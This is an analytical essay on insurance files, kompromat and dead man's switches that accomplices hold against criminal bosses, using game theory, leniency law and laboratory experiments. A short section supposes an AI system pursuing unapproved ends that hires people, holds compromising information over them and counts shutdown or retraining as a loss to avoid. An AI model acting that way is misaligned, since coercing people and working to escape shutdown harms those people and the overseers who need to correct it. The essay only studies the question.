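# Insurance files and dead man's switches held by accomplices against their bosses

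## What an insurance file is and what it is meant to do

An insurance file is a collection of evidence against a powerful person or organisation, which its holder arranges to have made public if they are harmed. People who work for criminals have kept such files on their employers, and so have political aides and leakers of state secrets. The release may depend on a dead man's switch, an arrangement that takes effect when the holder stops checking in.

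In an invented case, a driver works for a woman who runs a smuggling business. He carries her cash to suppliers and passes on her orders, which she gives him only aloud. After a year he knows enough to send her to prison, and he begins to fear that she will have him silenced. So he records her on his phone, copies the recordings to a memory stick and leaves the stick with an old friend. The driver will ring the friend every Sunday. If he misses two Sundays in a row, the friend is to take the stick to the police and to a newspaper.

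The boss in this story is the principal, meaning the person, organisation or AI system that gives the instructions and wants to keep them secret. The driver is her accomplice, who carries out or passes on the instructions and knows enough to expose her. His friend is the keeper of the file, though a lawyer or an online service could also do this. The missed calls are the trigger.

The boss may have something on the driver too, perhaps a video of him bribing a customs officer. Compromising information held over someone to make them obey or keep silent is called kompromat, a Russian term. Michael Mesquita, in an entry for Ledeneva's *The Global Encyclopaedia of Informality* (2018), traces the practice to the early Soviet security services, which gathered damaging material on members of the Communist Party. He also describes the "frozen files" that tax and law-enforcement agencies in post-Soviet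 states hold on officials and businesspeople. The agencies overlook what is in a file while its subject stays loyal, and open a criminal case if the subject becomes disloyal. The boss's video keeps the driver loyal in the same way, on a smaller scale. If he tells her that his recordings will come out if she ever uses the video, he is using them as counter-leverage, a threat to expose the principal that offsets her hold over him.

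An early and prominent use of the word "insurance" for such a file came in the summer of 2010. WikiLeaks had just published tens of thousands of classified documents on the war in Afghanistan. It then put a 1.4-gigabyte encrypted file on the same web page and called it insurance, as *Mysterious 'insurance file' posted on WikiLeaks* (2010) recounts. Unlike the driver, who holds recordings of a crime he is taking part in, a leaker holds an institution's documents.

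### Three uses

The driver might want three different things from his recordings, and it is easy to run them together.

An accomplice might keep an insurance file to stay alive. His boss has a reason to kill him, because he could then no longer reveal her secrets. The file is meant to ensure that they would come out anyway. Whether that deters her depends on what she believes about the file and what else she has to lose.

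He might also want to be free of her blackmail. Suppose he tries to quit and she threatens to send the customs video to the police. He answers that if she does, he will release the recordings. He is trying to neutralize the kompromat, which means making it too damaging for her to use. He is not yet trying to expose her, which means making her conduct known to people who can act on it. His threat does not need a dead man's switch, because he will be alive to release the recordings himself if she carries out hers.

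The driver might instead want leniency from prosecutors, which is a pardon, immunity or lighter penalty that an accomplice gets in return for evidence. He needs no trigger because he hands over the memory stick himself.

Deterrence and counter-leverage both depend on the file staying closed. The sociologists Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019) explain why in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, which treats compromising information as a kind of hostage. Its holder can get the other party punished by passing it to the police or some other enforcer, so the other party has a reason to behave. They take the idea from a puzzle that the economist Thomas Schelling set in 1960. A kidnapper would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence but cannot make the promise believable. Schelling's solution was for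 the prisoner to confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he had nothing to confess, to commit such an act in front of the kidnapper.

Gambetta and Przepiorka point out that this bond ends if the police or the press learn of the act some other way. A driver who releases his own recordings therefore punishes his boss but loses his means of restraining her. Blackmailers face the same limit. Pearce (2017), in *Kompromat used to be a KGB tool in the Soviet Union*, describes the case of Khadija Ismayilova, an Azerbaijani journalist whom someone secretly filmed having sex and then ordered to leave or see the footage leaked. She refused. The blackmailer put the footage online over the next two years, which hurt her reputation but left him or her with nothing to bargain with.

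Gambetta and Przepiorka also distinguish one-sided holds from mutual ones. A gang that makes a recruit confess to a crime, and confesses nothing in return, has a one-sided hold. When each party could ruin the other, they call it mutually assured destruction. With his recordings, the driver is trying to make a one-sided hold mutual. In their account, though, people hand over compromising material willingly, to earn trust. The driver recorded his boss without asking, and if she finds out, she may trust him much less.

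Another difficulty with a mutual hold is that the driver's voice is also on the recordings, so he may go to prison alongside her if he releases them while he is alive. Daniel Ellsberg argued in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), that a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the person making it. He was writing about states, but the point applies here too. It matters much more when the file is used as counter-leverage than when it is meant to deter murder, because a driver who has been killed can't be imprisoned for what the file reveals.

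To seek leniency with the file, an accomplice has to open it to prosecutors. In American federal courts, a defendant who gives "substantial assistance" against someone else can get a lower sentence, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2013) lists what a judge may weigh in deciding how much lower. The list includes how truthful, complete and reliable the information is, and how promptly the defendant offered it. A driver who kept his recordings to himself for three years because silence kept him safe has therefore lost some of their value in seeking a lower sentence. The Commission also lists any danger to the defendant or the defendant's family that results from helping, and so recognizes that opening the file can bring on the harm it was meant to prevent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Mandatory Minimum Sentences*, a court can ordinarily go below a statutory minimum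 on this ground only if the government asks it to.

The quality of the evidence also matters differently. Mesquita observes that kompromat can work whether it is genuine, invented or a mixture. A bluff might likewise keep the driver alive for as long as his boss believed it, but it would get him nothing from a prosecutor.

### Declared and secret files

A file is declared if the holder has told the principal about it, and secret if the principal does not know it exists. In the story so far, the driver has only left the stick with his friend. Until he tells his boss, it gives him no protection, because she cannot fear recordings she has never heard of. If she kills him, the recordings will come out and may well convict her, but that revenge or justice will come too late to protect him.

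So the driver has to tell his boss about the file if he wants to deter her or use it as counter-leverage. He doesn't need to tell her to seek leniency from prosecutors, and he has good reason to keep quiet until he goes to them, because a boss who doesn't know about the memory stick won't search for it, pressure the friend, or start giving her orders through someone else.

Someone who declares a file may also have to prove what is in it. Mail & Guardian's *WikiLeaks posts huge encrypted file to the web* (2010) reported that the group's file was 20 times the size of the 77,000 military documents it had released the month before, and that the cryptographer Paul Kocher told reporters no one had any chance of working out the contents. The driver can prove what he has more easily, because his boss knows what she said to him and he can play her a minute of it, though she cannot know how much more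 he has or how many copies exist.

News of a declared file may also reach people other than its target. In 2013 Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, let it be known that his archive would come out if anything happened to him. The security writer Bruce Schneier doubted that Snowden had thought this through. Schneier (2013) wrote in *Snowden's Dead Man's Switch* that, in Snowden's place, he would worry more about being killed to get the documents released than to suppress them. Several readers replied that the United States would now have to protect Snowden from everybody else. Both could be right. The people the driver has to worry about are his boss's rivals, who would welcome the publication of the recordings and could trigger it by making him miss two Sundays.

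### The switch and the person who can refuse to pull it

The dead man's switch began as railway equipment. A steam locomotive carried a fireman as well as a driver, but electric trains had no fire to tend and left the driver alone in the cab, as How It Works' *What is the dead man's handle?* explains. The remedy was a knob on top of the controller handle, with a spring so weak that the driver's hand held it down without effort. According to Scientific American's *The New York Subway Instruction Car* (1904), if a motorman on the new subway let go of the handle while the train was running, the current shut off at once and the emergency brakes came on. An old newspaper item, *Show ingenuity of inventors*, credits the handle with ending a favourite horror of storytellers, the elevated train speeding through the dark with a dead man at the controls.

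Engineers call a device like this fail-safe, because the machine stops if it loses its operator. An insurance file is what they call a fail-deadly system, in which the owner's absence triggers an action. The US Strategic Air Command built one for its nuclear bombers that, once armed, would set off the weapons if the aircraft sank below a certain height.

In both versions the accomplice's silence is the signal to release the file, and it is easy to misread. In 2003 a train driver near Sydney died of a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his body kept the dead man's pedal down. Many trains now also have a vigilance device, which makes the driver release the pedal and press it again at intervals. The Sunday phone call is a similar check, but a captor could force the accomplice to make it at gunpoint, and his friend would think he was safe. The file can also be released when nobody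 wants it to be. Deathswitch, a website that ran from 2006 until it went out of business in 2015, asked its users for a password at set intervals and sent out their stored emails if they failed to answer several prompts. A program like that would send the emails whether the user had been murdered or was in hospital for a long time.

A friend or lawyer can tell the difference and make enquiries before doing anything drastic, but may also decide not to release the file, out of fear or because the boss has paid him. A partial answer is to give people copies they cannot read. Nextgov's *How Edward Snowden's Encrypted Insurance File Might Work* (2013) reports the journalist Glenn Greenwald's account that Snowden gave encrypted copies to many people around the world and arranged for them to get access if something happened to him. Encryption stops a keeper from leaking the file early or selling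 its contents, but the same problems then apply to whoever or whatever holds the key.

Members of a cryptographers' mailing list discussed that July how the two kinds of release look to the person under threat. One suggested that Snowden had simply left the key with a lawyer. The pseudonymous StealthMonger (2013), in *dead man switch*, replied that an adversary could inspect a program whose code was public and confirm that it would release the secret when the messages stopped, but could not confirm what someone had told a lawyer. An adversary who learned the lawyer's identity could also interfere. StealthMonger still thought the lawyer a strong idea, because the agency could not safely assume that the claim was a bluff. Ellsberg's reasoning supports automatic release, since he lists binding oneself irrevocably among the ways to make a threat believable. However, automatic release also removes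 the chance to call off the disclosure. A commenter on Schneier's post proposed a compromise in which release is automatic unless a majority of a secret committee stops it, with each member holding one piece of the key that disables the switch.

### The question about AI

An AI principal is an AI system that gives people instructions in pursuit of ends its developer and operator did not approve. Suppose such a system held compromising information on the people it had hired, and they had recorded its orders. The recordings might cancel its hold over them, or expose the AI to people able to stop it. They might also do neither, perhaps because no one could show that the orders came from that particular system, a problem known as attribution.

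The evidence is lopsided, because a file that works is never released and outsiders rarely hear of it. Active mafiosi also make poor interview subjects, as Washington Monthly's *how violence is a source of trust* (2013) notes, following Gambetta. Theory can work out when a boss should hold back, given her beliefs, and laboratory experiments can test whether people act that way when a few euros are at stake. The leakers' cases show how people build switches in practice, but seldom whether the switch kept them safe. A murder case with a full court record allows a much closer look at one middleman and his recordings, while shorter reports on other aides and fixers suggest the range of outcomes. Court rulings establish when an accomplice's recording counts as evidence. Tests and incidents involving AI systems show what those systems have done so far, which is a weak guide to what a more capable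 one would do with people it employed.

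## When the threat of release deters a boss

Suppose the driver has now told his boss about the memory stick. She can have him killed, or she can leave him alone and hope that he keeps quiet. A small model of her choice needs four quantities. L is what she loses if the police learn of her crimes (for an AI principal, it might be shutdown or retraining). K is the cost and risk of the killing itself, including a hired killer's fee and the chance of a murder charge. The letter *a* is the chance that she is exposed if the driver lives, and *d* is the chance that she is exposed if he dies. Leaving him alive costs her *a*L on average, and killing him costs K + *d*L. If she simply compares the two, she spares him when

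*a*L ≤ K + *d*L.

In this example, L is 100, K is 10, and she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he will talk sooner or later, so *a* is 0.30. If he has no file, his death leaves only a 5 per cent chance of exposure. Her expected loss is then 15 if she kills him and 30 if she spares him, so she kills him. If she believes in the file, *d* might be 0.60, which allows for a friend who loses his nerve or a detective who does nothing. Her expected loss from killing him rises to 70, so she spares him. Then the police begin offering deals to accomplices, and she comes to think there is an 80 per cent chance that he will talk. Her expected loss is now 80 if she spares him and still 70 if she kills him, so the file no longer protects him, even though *d* has not changed.

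The condition can also be written as (*a* − *d*)L ≤ K, so killing the driver benefits the boss only if it cuts her chance of exposure by more than K/L, which is ten percentage points here. The file therefore doesn't have to be very reliable. With *a* at 0.30, it deters her if she puts *d* at 0.20 or higher. A boss with less to lose might not need deterring. If L were below 40, she would spare a driver who had no file, because K would exceed the expected loss she avoided by killing him. If *d* is higher than *a*, killing him increases her risk, so the more she has to lose, the more she wants him alive. With the file in place, his death would add 30 to her expected loss no matter who killed him, which gives her a reason to guard him against rivals who want the recordings published.

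The game theorist Reinhard Selten put a very similar choice at the end of a model of kidnapping in 1976. The kidnapper demands a ransom, the family makes an offer, and the kidnapper then releases the hostage or kills him. Selten made the chance of capture the same either way, so killing is never the better choice, because it forfeits the ransom and brings a penalty at least as heavy. *Kidnapping Model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) lets the chance of capture depend on whether the kidnapper kills the hostage. If the police search harder after a murder, he has even more reason to release the hostage. If release makes capture likelier, killing may become the better choice. The model fits the boss's choice if the ransom is zero, capture brings a loss of L, and killing adds a loss of K whether or not the police catch anyone. A driver without a file is in danger because he remains a witness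 for as long as he lives, which makes the boss's capture likelier if he is spared. By keeping a file, the driver tries to make capture likelier if he is killed.

Selten also allowed for a kidnapper who kills without calculating. In his game, the chance of this is the share of the demand that the family fails to meet, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. If the constant is 0.4 and the family offers half the demand, there is a 20 per cent chance that the kidnapper kills the hostage in anger. The driver's boss might also kill him in a rage. The file does not reduce that risk, and the way he tells her about it could increase it.

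She could also calculate from a wrong estimate. Suppose she is sure that the driver's friend will be too frightened to act, and puts *d* at 0.15 when it is really 0.60. Her expected loss then seems to be 25 if she has the driver killed and 30 if she doesn't, so she orders the killing, the friend goes to the police, and she goes to prison. The driver's safety depends on her estimates, even when they are wrong. Ellsberg ended his lecture with a similar caution that, because the payoffs are subjective estimates, successful blackmail is an art that logic cannot settle.

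### What the boss has to believe

For the file to protect the driver, the boss has to believe both that he will stay silent if she leaves him alone, which keeps *a* low, and that the file will come out if she kills him, which keeps *d* high.

Schelling (1980) analyzes a two-player game with this structure in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. One player is tempted to make a move that hurts the other. The second player can threaten to punish the move, but the threat alone will not stop the first player, who expects to be exploited if he holds back and would rather be punished. The second player has to commit both to punishing the move if it comes and to not exploiting the first player if it doesn't. The driver has this problem once the police begin offering deals. His boss fully believes that killing him would probably expose her, but she thinks that sparing him would be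 worse.

*Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) separates the same two beliefs in its model of bargaining over ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's data and demand payment. The model gives the attacker one score for trust and another for the credibility of the threat.

If the file is set for release after the driver's death, keeping it secret leaves *d* at 0.05. Schelling writes that the other side has to receive both the threat and the commitment behind it, and that someone who cannot be reached is hard to threaten. He adds that a threat does no good against a person already committed to the act. The driver should therefore tell his boss about the file well before she has hired anyone to kill him.

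Schelling illustrates a convincing threat with a man who visibly carries explosives rigged to kill both him and anyone who attacks him. He may be safer than if he controlled the detonation himself. Another method is to hand the threat to an agent whose salary or business reputation depends on carrying it out, and who suffers none of the other consequences. A lawyer known for following instructions fits this description better than a frightened friend. Schelling also warns that any loophole the other side can see weakens the threat, and that threats work best when they are tied to visible events. By this reasoning, two missed Sunday calls are a better trigger than "if she murders me", because a murder can be made to look like a car accident, and the friend holding the file might spend months wondering which it was.

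All this favours automatic release, but a less reliable arrangement can also deter a boss. The boss in the example spares the driver if she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of exposure after his death, and a friend who will probably make enquiries but may lose his nerve can still create that much risk.

Extra copies protect the driver up to a point. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that she could find and destroy any one copy before it did harm. With a single copy, *d* is 0.16 and her expected loss from killing him is 26, so she kills him. With two copies hidden separately, the chance that at least one survives is 36 per cent, *d* rises to about 0.25, and her expected loss from killing him rises to about 35, so she spares him. But a second keeper might also talk while the driver is alive. If that risk raised *a* from 0.30 to 0.36, she would kill him despite the second copy.

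**Silence while alive** is harder to make believable because the boss has to rely on the driver's promise. According to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, a promise burdens the person who makes it when it succeeds, unlike a threat, which does so when it fails. The boss knows that each month of silence means the driver gives up whatever prosecutors would have offered him.

Courts can enforce the promises businesses make. Schelling remarks that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a firm they could not sue. The driver has no such privilege. Ginsburg and Shechtman's *Blackmail* quotes an English appeal judge, Lord Justice Scrutton, who held that an agreement to keep quiet about a crime in return for money is itself illegal. If the boss pays for silence and doesn't get it, she cannot sue the driver.

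So the driver needs a reason of his own to stay silent, and she has to be able to see it. Schelling's kidnapped prisoner provided one with a confession, and the customs video provides one for the driver. He probably hates that video, but it is one of the reasons she puts *a* at only 0.30, and it may protect him as much as his own recordings do. If he destroyed it, she might conclude that nothing stopped him from going to the police. She kills him once *a* is above 0.70, even if she fully believes in his file.

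### Bluffing

Because her beliefs are what count, the driver may not need a file. Suppose he has recorded nothing but tells her that he has, and she gives the story a probability of *b*. Her estimate of exposure after his death is then

*d* = 0.05 + 0.55*b*,

which runs from 0.05 if she is sure he is lying to 0.60 if she is sure he isn't. She spares him when *d* is at least 0.20, so *b* has to be at least 0.27 or so. She can think he is probably bluffing and still leave him alone. By the same arithmetic, a real file that she gives one chance in five of existing will not save him.

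Telling her about the recordings shows her that he is the kind of employee who makes them, and she may decide that he is closer to the police than she thought. This applies to real files too. The announcement is meant to raise *d*, but it can also raise *a*. The next table gives the belief he needs in that case.

| Her estimate that he will talk if he lives (*a*) | Lowest belief in the file (*b*) that protects him |
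|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | No belief is high enough |

A bluff that works on a boss who mostly trusts the accomplice can fail on one who is already suspicious, whom he has more reason to fear. When he tells a boss about the file, he would do better to present it as something he hopes never to use than as the start of a negotiation.

### Why evidence on both sides usually ends in silence

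So far the driver has used the file to guard against murder. As counter-leverage, it has to stop his boss from using the customs video. Suppose exposure would do 40 units of harm to him and 100 to her. If she releases the video, he has much less to lose by releasing the recordings, and the same is true the other way round. Neither gains anything by exposing the other, and whoever goes first can expect retaliation, so both naturally keep their evidence and say nothing. Gambetta and Przepiorka, who went on to test the idea on students in a laboratory, point out that such threats are also easy to carry out, because the police do the punishing and need not know that anyone is using them.

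The threat's weakness is that once the video is out, the driver gains nothing by releasing recordings that also incriminate him. If his boss thinks he would see it that way, she can release the video without fear. Ellsberg lists three ways around this problem besides binding oneself in advance: putting up a forfeit, leaving the other side unsure what would be rational, and appearing to be irrational. Schelling suggests feigning a desire for revenge so strong that self-harm would not matter, but notes that the truly vengeful find this easiest. In Selten's kidnapping game, the threat depends on the kidnapper's temper. If the constant for killing in anger is set to zero, so that the kidnapper kills only by calculation, the highest ransom the family will pay also falls to zero.

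The law can also supply the missing motive. *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2005) models a one-off corrupt deal in which an entrepreneur pays a bureaucrat in advance for an illegal favour. The bureaucrat could keep the bribe and do nothing, and the entrepreneur could not sue him. But they can agree to create hard evidence of the deal, such as a signed note, which both then hold. This is risky because the authorities may audit them and can convict them only if such evidence exists.

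Say the fine is 100 and the chance of an audit is 30 per cent. If the bureaucrat cheats the entrepreneur, she expects to lose 30 in fines by saying nothing, but is certain to lose 100 by reporting him. He would cheat because he knows she won't report him, and she can foresee this, so she never pays the bribe. Buccirossi and Spagnolo's first result is that such one-off deals do not take place when the law offers no leniency.

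Suppose the law now reduces the fine to 20 for anyone who comes forward. If he cheats her, she pays 20 by reporting him and expects to pay 30 by staying silent, so her threat to report is believable. He does the favour to avoid being reported. She then keeps quiet, because if they were convicted she would also lose the value of the favour. The reduced fine, which was meant to break up criminal partnerships, has made this one possible. Their general result is that this happens whenever the reduced fine is no higher than the expected fine for staying silent, provided the law doesn't pay rewards for reporting.

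A large enough reward has the opposite effect. If the favour is worth 200 to the entrepreneur, a completed deal is worth 110 to her after the risk of an audit, leaving aside the bribe she has already paid. A reward above 110 would make her report the bureaucrat even after he had kept his side of the deal. He would expect this and refuse to take part. Buccirossi and Spagnolo therefore argue that moderate leniency can help occasional criminals trust each other, while well-designed generous rewards do not.

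A police deal therefore affects the two uses of the driver's file differently. A modest deal strengthens his counter-leverage, because his boss can now believe that he would go to the police if she used the video. It doesn't make release after his death more believable, because he would no longer have a sentence to fear. Its only effect on that threat is to raise *a*, by giving him a reason to talk while he is alive. A deal that stops her from blackmailing him may therefore also persuade her to kill him.

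It is less clear how far the result applies to a violent boss. Buccirossi and Spagnolo extend their model to a case where one partner is known to enjoy taking violent revenge. That partner can enforce a deal without documents, and they note that the two would then choose not to create any. This fits the smuggling business, where the boss gives her orders aloud and the only recordings are the ones the driver made secretly. In the extension, moderate leniency does not break up deals enforced by violence. To do that, the reward for informing must exceed what the informer could expect from continuing the deal. Buccirossi and Spagnolo also assume that the violent partner cannot reach an informer, either because the police protect the informer or because the other party goes straight to jail. A driver who has seen how his boss treats informers may doubt that he would be safe.

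Leniency can help bosses in another way. Piccolo and Immordino, in *Organised Crime, Insider Information and Optimal Leniency*, study deals offered to low-ranking criminals and find that the benefits these informers expect can favour their bosses and make crime more profitable. Presumably a recruit who can count on a deal if things go wrong will take the job for less money, though the deal hurts his boss once he is ready to take it. In their model, the amnesty that minimizes crime excludes some informers with useful information.

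A careful boss decides who knows what before anyone starts recording. Sharing secrets helps a gang work together, because people who can incriminate each other have a reason to behave, but it also lets the police learn more from anyone they arrest. One way to limit the damage is a hierarchy in which the boss can incriminate every subordinate and none of them knows enough to incriminate her. Another is a set of small cells whose members hold evidence only on one another. The driver's boss has done neither. She relies on one man to carry her cash and orders, and has let him learn enough to convict her. A go-between would make it harder for him to record her, but she would then have the same problem with the go-between.

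### A recording cannot be handed back

The boss can't reliably end the standoff by buying the file, because the accomplice may keep a copy. In Ginsburg and Shechtman's standard example of blackmail, from their 1979 paper, someone photographs a temperance campaigner drinking whiskey and offers to sell him the negative. The negative was a single object, but the campaigner couldn't be sure there were no prints. A recording on a memory stick has no unique original to buy, since every copy can be identical.

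Gambetta and Przepiorka see compromising information as having an advantage over human hostages because it is easier to move, hide and store. But when a kidnapper frees his prisoner, everyone can see that he no longer has him. A driver who hands over the stick cannot prove that he kept no copy, even if that is true, so a boss who pays him once may expect to pay again.

A column on InvestSMART cites the American judge Richard Posner's observation that a blackmail victim who is not a criminal can threaten to go to the police in return. If the blackmailer then reveals the secret, the victim has nothing left to lose by reporting him. The smuggler cannot use that threat without drawing police attention to herself. If she doesn't trust the driver to stop asking for money, she can pay, refuse and hope he keeps quiet, or have him killed.

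The model can include this by adding M, the total she expects to pay him in future. Her expected loss from sparing him is then *a*L + M. If she fully believes in the file, she expects to lose 30 + M by sparing him and 70 by killing him, so he is safe until M passes 40. If she thinks there is only one chance in three that the file exists, her expected loss from killing him falls to about 33, and an M of 4 is enough to get him killed. Asking for money is therefore especially dangerous for a bluffer. Because M is her estimate, a driver who really wants only one payment may still be killed because she doubts it will be the last.

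Ginsburg and Shechtman note that the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, lists threats to accuse someone of a crime among those that count as extortion. A driver who uses his recordings to demand cash from his boss has therefore committed a new offence, which gives her something else to hold over him.

If the boss can't buy the file, she might still pay the driver a little extra each month for as long as nothing leaks. Schelling observes that two parties who don't trust each other with one large exchange can often manage a series of small ones, because each can stop if the other cheats and neither ever risks more than one instalment. However many copies the driver had kept, he would lose that income if he talked. If payments with a total value of 10 brought *a* down from 0.30 to 0.15, sparing him would cost her 25 instead of 30.

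## Laboratory experiments on partners who hold evidence against each other

In theory, the threat of exposure can restrain a partner who might otherwise cheat. Several research teams have tested whether people use or believe such threats by having students play for a few euros in games where one player could get another fined.

### Hawks and doves in Bologna

Gambetta and Przepiorka had 186 students at the University of Bologna play a computer "venture game" modelled on a robbery, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. Each player decides whether to trust the other or stay out, and if either stays out, both receive 4.50 euros. If both trust, a coin toss decides who guards the loot. The guard can share it, so that each gets 6.50, or run off with it, which earns the guard 8.50 and costs the other player 1 euro. Two players who both intend to run should stay out, because an even chance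 of winning 8.50 or losing 1 averages only 3.75.

The first eight rounds left some players with a record they might want to hide. Students who chose to run off with the loot three or more times were labeled "hawks" (94 students), and the rest were labeled "doves" (92). None of them knew in advance that they would be labeled.

The students then continued in two groups, one with penalties and one without. In the penalty group, at the end of a round in which both partners had trusted, a player who knew the other was a hawk could pay 0.50 euros to take 4 euros from them. This represents a call to the police, which harms the culprit a lot and the caller only a little. Doves could not be penalized. Both groups played nine rounds in which the computer showed everyone's label, then nine in which each player chose whether to reveal it.

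Two known hawks each decided whether to penalize the other, and could answer yes, no, or "no unless my partner chooses yes". If both gave the conditional answer, neither was penalized. If one gave it and the other said yes, the computer penalized both. The conditional answer is the closest the game comes to a dead man's switch, because it let a hawk set up retaliation in advance that the partner could not escape by striking first.

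Purely selfish players should have ignored the penalty, because a hawk who has already lost the loot gains nothing by spending another 0.50 on revenge. The penalty deters hawks from running with the loot only if enough hawks are vengeful. A hawk guarding the loot gets 6.50 by sharing it, 8.50 by running unpunished and 4.50 by running and being penalized, so sharing is the better choice only if the chance of a penalty is above one half.

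The next table shows how often players trusted their partner and chose to share, calculated from the regression results in Gambetta and Przepiorka's online supplement.

| Who met whom | How labels came out | Cooperation without penalty | Cooperation with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk and hawk | Automatically | 23% | 39% |
| Hawk and hawk | Both chose to reveal | 10% | 67% |
| Dove and dove | Automatically | 63% | 79% |
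| Dove and dove | Both chose to reveal | 63% | 75% |

Hawks cooperated with each other more when they could be penalized, whether the computer revealed their labels (p = 0.032) or they revealed the labels themselves (p < 0.001). In the second case, they cooperated about as much as doves did (67 and 75 per cent, not a significant difference).

The result for automatic labels is less certain than its p-value suggests. Pairs of doves also cooperated more in the penalty group, by the same 16 percentage points as the hawks, even though doves could not penalize each other. Different students played with and without penalties, so part of the hawks' increase may come from differences between the students in the two groups.

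The increase from 10 to 67 per cent is too large to explain that way, but it comes from very few people. Hawks in the penalty group revealed their labels only 22 per cent of the time, so when two hawks met, both would have done so about one time in twenty. If the hawks were split evenly between the groups, the 67 per cent is based on roughly a dozen decisions. Those hawks had also chosen to reveal their labels, and may have been the players who already understood the game. If so, the penalty alone would not have had such a large effect on everyone else.

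Hawks revealed their labels 44 per cent of the time when there was no penalty, twice as often as when there was one (p = 0.004). Gambetta and Przepiorka had predicted the opposite, because a hawk who reveals the label becomes easier to trust. They concluded that most of their hawks were unsophisticated opportunists who hid their misdeeds by instinct. Hiding a label gained the hawks no trust, because partners assumed that anyone who hid one was a hawk, but it kept them safe from the penalty. If people are this reluctant to hand over damaging material about themselves, few mutual holds will begin by agreement. The driver's secret recordings are closer to the rounds with automatic labels, where the hold existed whether or not the players wanted it.

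When a hawk met a dove, only the dove could impose a penalty. Under automatic labelling, the penalty cut the share of doves who stayed out of such a venture from 67 to 26 per cent, but raised the share of hawks who stayed out from 7 to 55 per cent. A boss who learns that her driver has recordings may likewise stop giving him work, even if she never thinks of harming him.

### Reporting a partner who cheats

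Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011), in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, studied illegal price-fixing with 256 students in Rome. Two sellers choose prices between 0 and 12. If both charge 3, the competitive price, each earns 100 points, and if both charge 9, each earns 180. A seller who drops to 7 while the other stays at 9 earns 296 and leaves the partner with 20. The sellers may discuss prices beforehand, but doing so counts as forming a cartel and exposes both to a fine. Either can also report the cartel after seeing what the other charged. In the basic version, a seller who reports still pays the full fine.

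Players tried to form a cartel 59 per cent of the time when the fine was 200 points (1 euro) and the authorities had a 10 per cent chance of discovering the cartel themselves. When the experimenters removed the option to report and changed nothing else, the figure fell to 31.8 per cent. Players seem to have wanted the option as a way to punish a partner who cheated, since removing it should have led to more cartels if they had seen it mainly as a danger. Only about one in five players whose partner alone had undercut the agreed price reported the cartel.

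They were less willing to do so when it meant paying a higher fine. At a fine of 1,000 points, between 3 and 13 per cent of cheated players reported, depending on the chance of discovery. Being cheated cost a player at most 160 points, far less than the fine. Raising the fine to 1,000 while cutting the chance of discovery to 2 per cent, which left the expected fine from discovery unchanged, also reduced attempts to form cartels by 21 percentage points. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that players no longer believed the threat to report. The driver's threat to release his recordings has the same weakness.

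In other versions, a player who reported alone paid no fine. More than half of those who undercut their partner reported the cartel at the same moment, before the partner could find out. Without this immunity, almost none did. Attempts to form cartels fell to about 34 per cent at the lower fine. Buccirossi and Spagnolo's model showed how a reduced fine can make a cheated partner's threat believable. In the Rome experiment, the cheat could report first, pay nothing and leave the victim unable to retaliate. If prosecutors would forgive the driver's bribe to the customs officer in return for his recordings, his boss could no longer use the video to threaten him once he had made the deal.

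The comparison between 59 and 31.8 per cent also has a weakness, because each version was run in a single session of 32 students. Any student could meet any other, so each session strictly counts as one independent observation. The companion paper *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) offers some support, reporting that fines without leniency made cartels rarer but raised the prices they charged, because players used the fines to punish each other.

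Schikora's (2011) bribery experiment, *Bringing good and bad Whistle-blowers to the Lab*, gave one partner a more direct threat. In Munich, 102 participants played ten rounds each in fixed pairs of a client and an official. The client could offer a bribe of up to 20 points, which was worth three times as much to the official. The official could return it, keep it and do nothing, or do the client a favour. The favour benefited the client but took 6 points from the official and 48 from other participants. In one version, a cheated client could give up 6 points to expose the deal and wipe out what the official had gained from the bribe.

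Officials who had received a bribe did the favour 71 per cent of the time when the client could expose them, and 43 per cent when nobody could. With only 33 pairs in the comparison, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.071). Cheated clients exposed the official in 40 per cent of cases, at their own expense.

The effect was clearest for bribes of 5 to 9 points, where officials kept their side of the deal 74 per cent of the time with the threat and 33 per cent without it, a significant difference. For larger bribes the threat made no detectable difference, probably because officials who hoped for more large bribes already had a reason to keep the deal. By the same reasoning, the driver's recordings matter most when he and his boss have little to gain from staying on good terms.

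Schikora also tried a version in which the official could report the deal before the client did, keep the proceeds of the bribe and lose only 3 points. Officials reported first about a third of the time, and the share who did the favour fell back to 43 per cent. As in the cartel game, the threat became much less effective once the person under threat could safely go to the authorities first.

In *Asymmetric Sanctions and Corruption* (2026), Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues used a model and Chinese prosecution data to study a 1997 reform. They found that offering leniency to both the giver and the taker of a bribe can weaken the incentive to report it. One possible reason comes from Buccirossi and Spagnolo's model, in which moderate leniency helps corrupt partners trust each other.

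### Trust without a threat

Partners in crime can also learn whom to trust from past behaviour. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma*, tested this on 378 students in Rome, in a game where players had no way to turn each other in. In each of 30 rounds, a player could take a safe payment of 2 units or team up with someone from a fixed group of six. The first partner rolled a die in private and reported a number, true or not, and then the second did the same. If the numbers matched, each partner earned that many units. If the second reported exactly one less than the first, the second earned the sum of both numbers and the first got nothing. Any other combination paid neither. Two liars who both reported a six got 6 units each, but the second could get 11 by reporting a five.

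Some players had private records, which showed only their current partner's last reported number, with or without a symbol identifying that partner. Others had public records, which showed the last numbers and symbols of everyone in the group who had teamed up. When the first partner reported a six, the second matched it 74 per cent of the time with public records, compared with 45 and 42 per cent in the two private versions. Pairs with public records reported a double six in 39 per cent of their ventures, compared with 12 and 9 per cent for pairs with private records. By chance, more of the students given public records had taken part in many earlier experiments, but the difference remained when Andrighetto and colleagues controlled for this.

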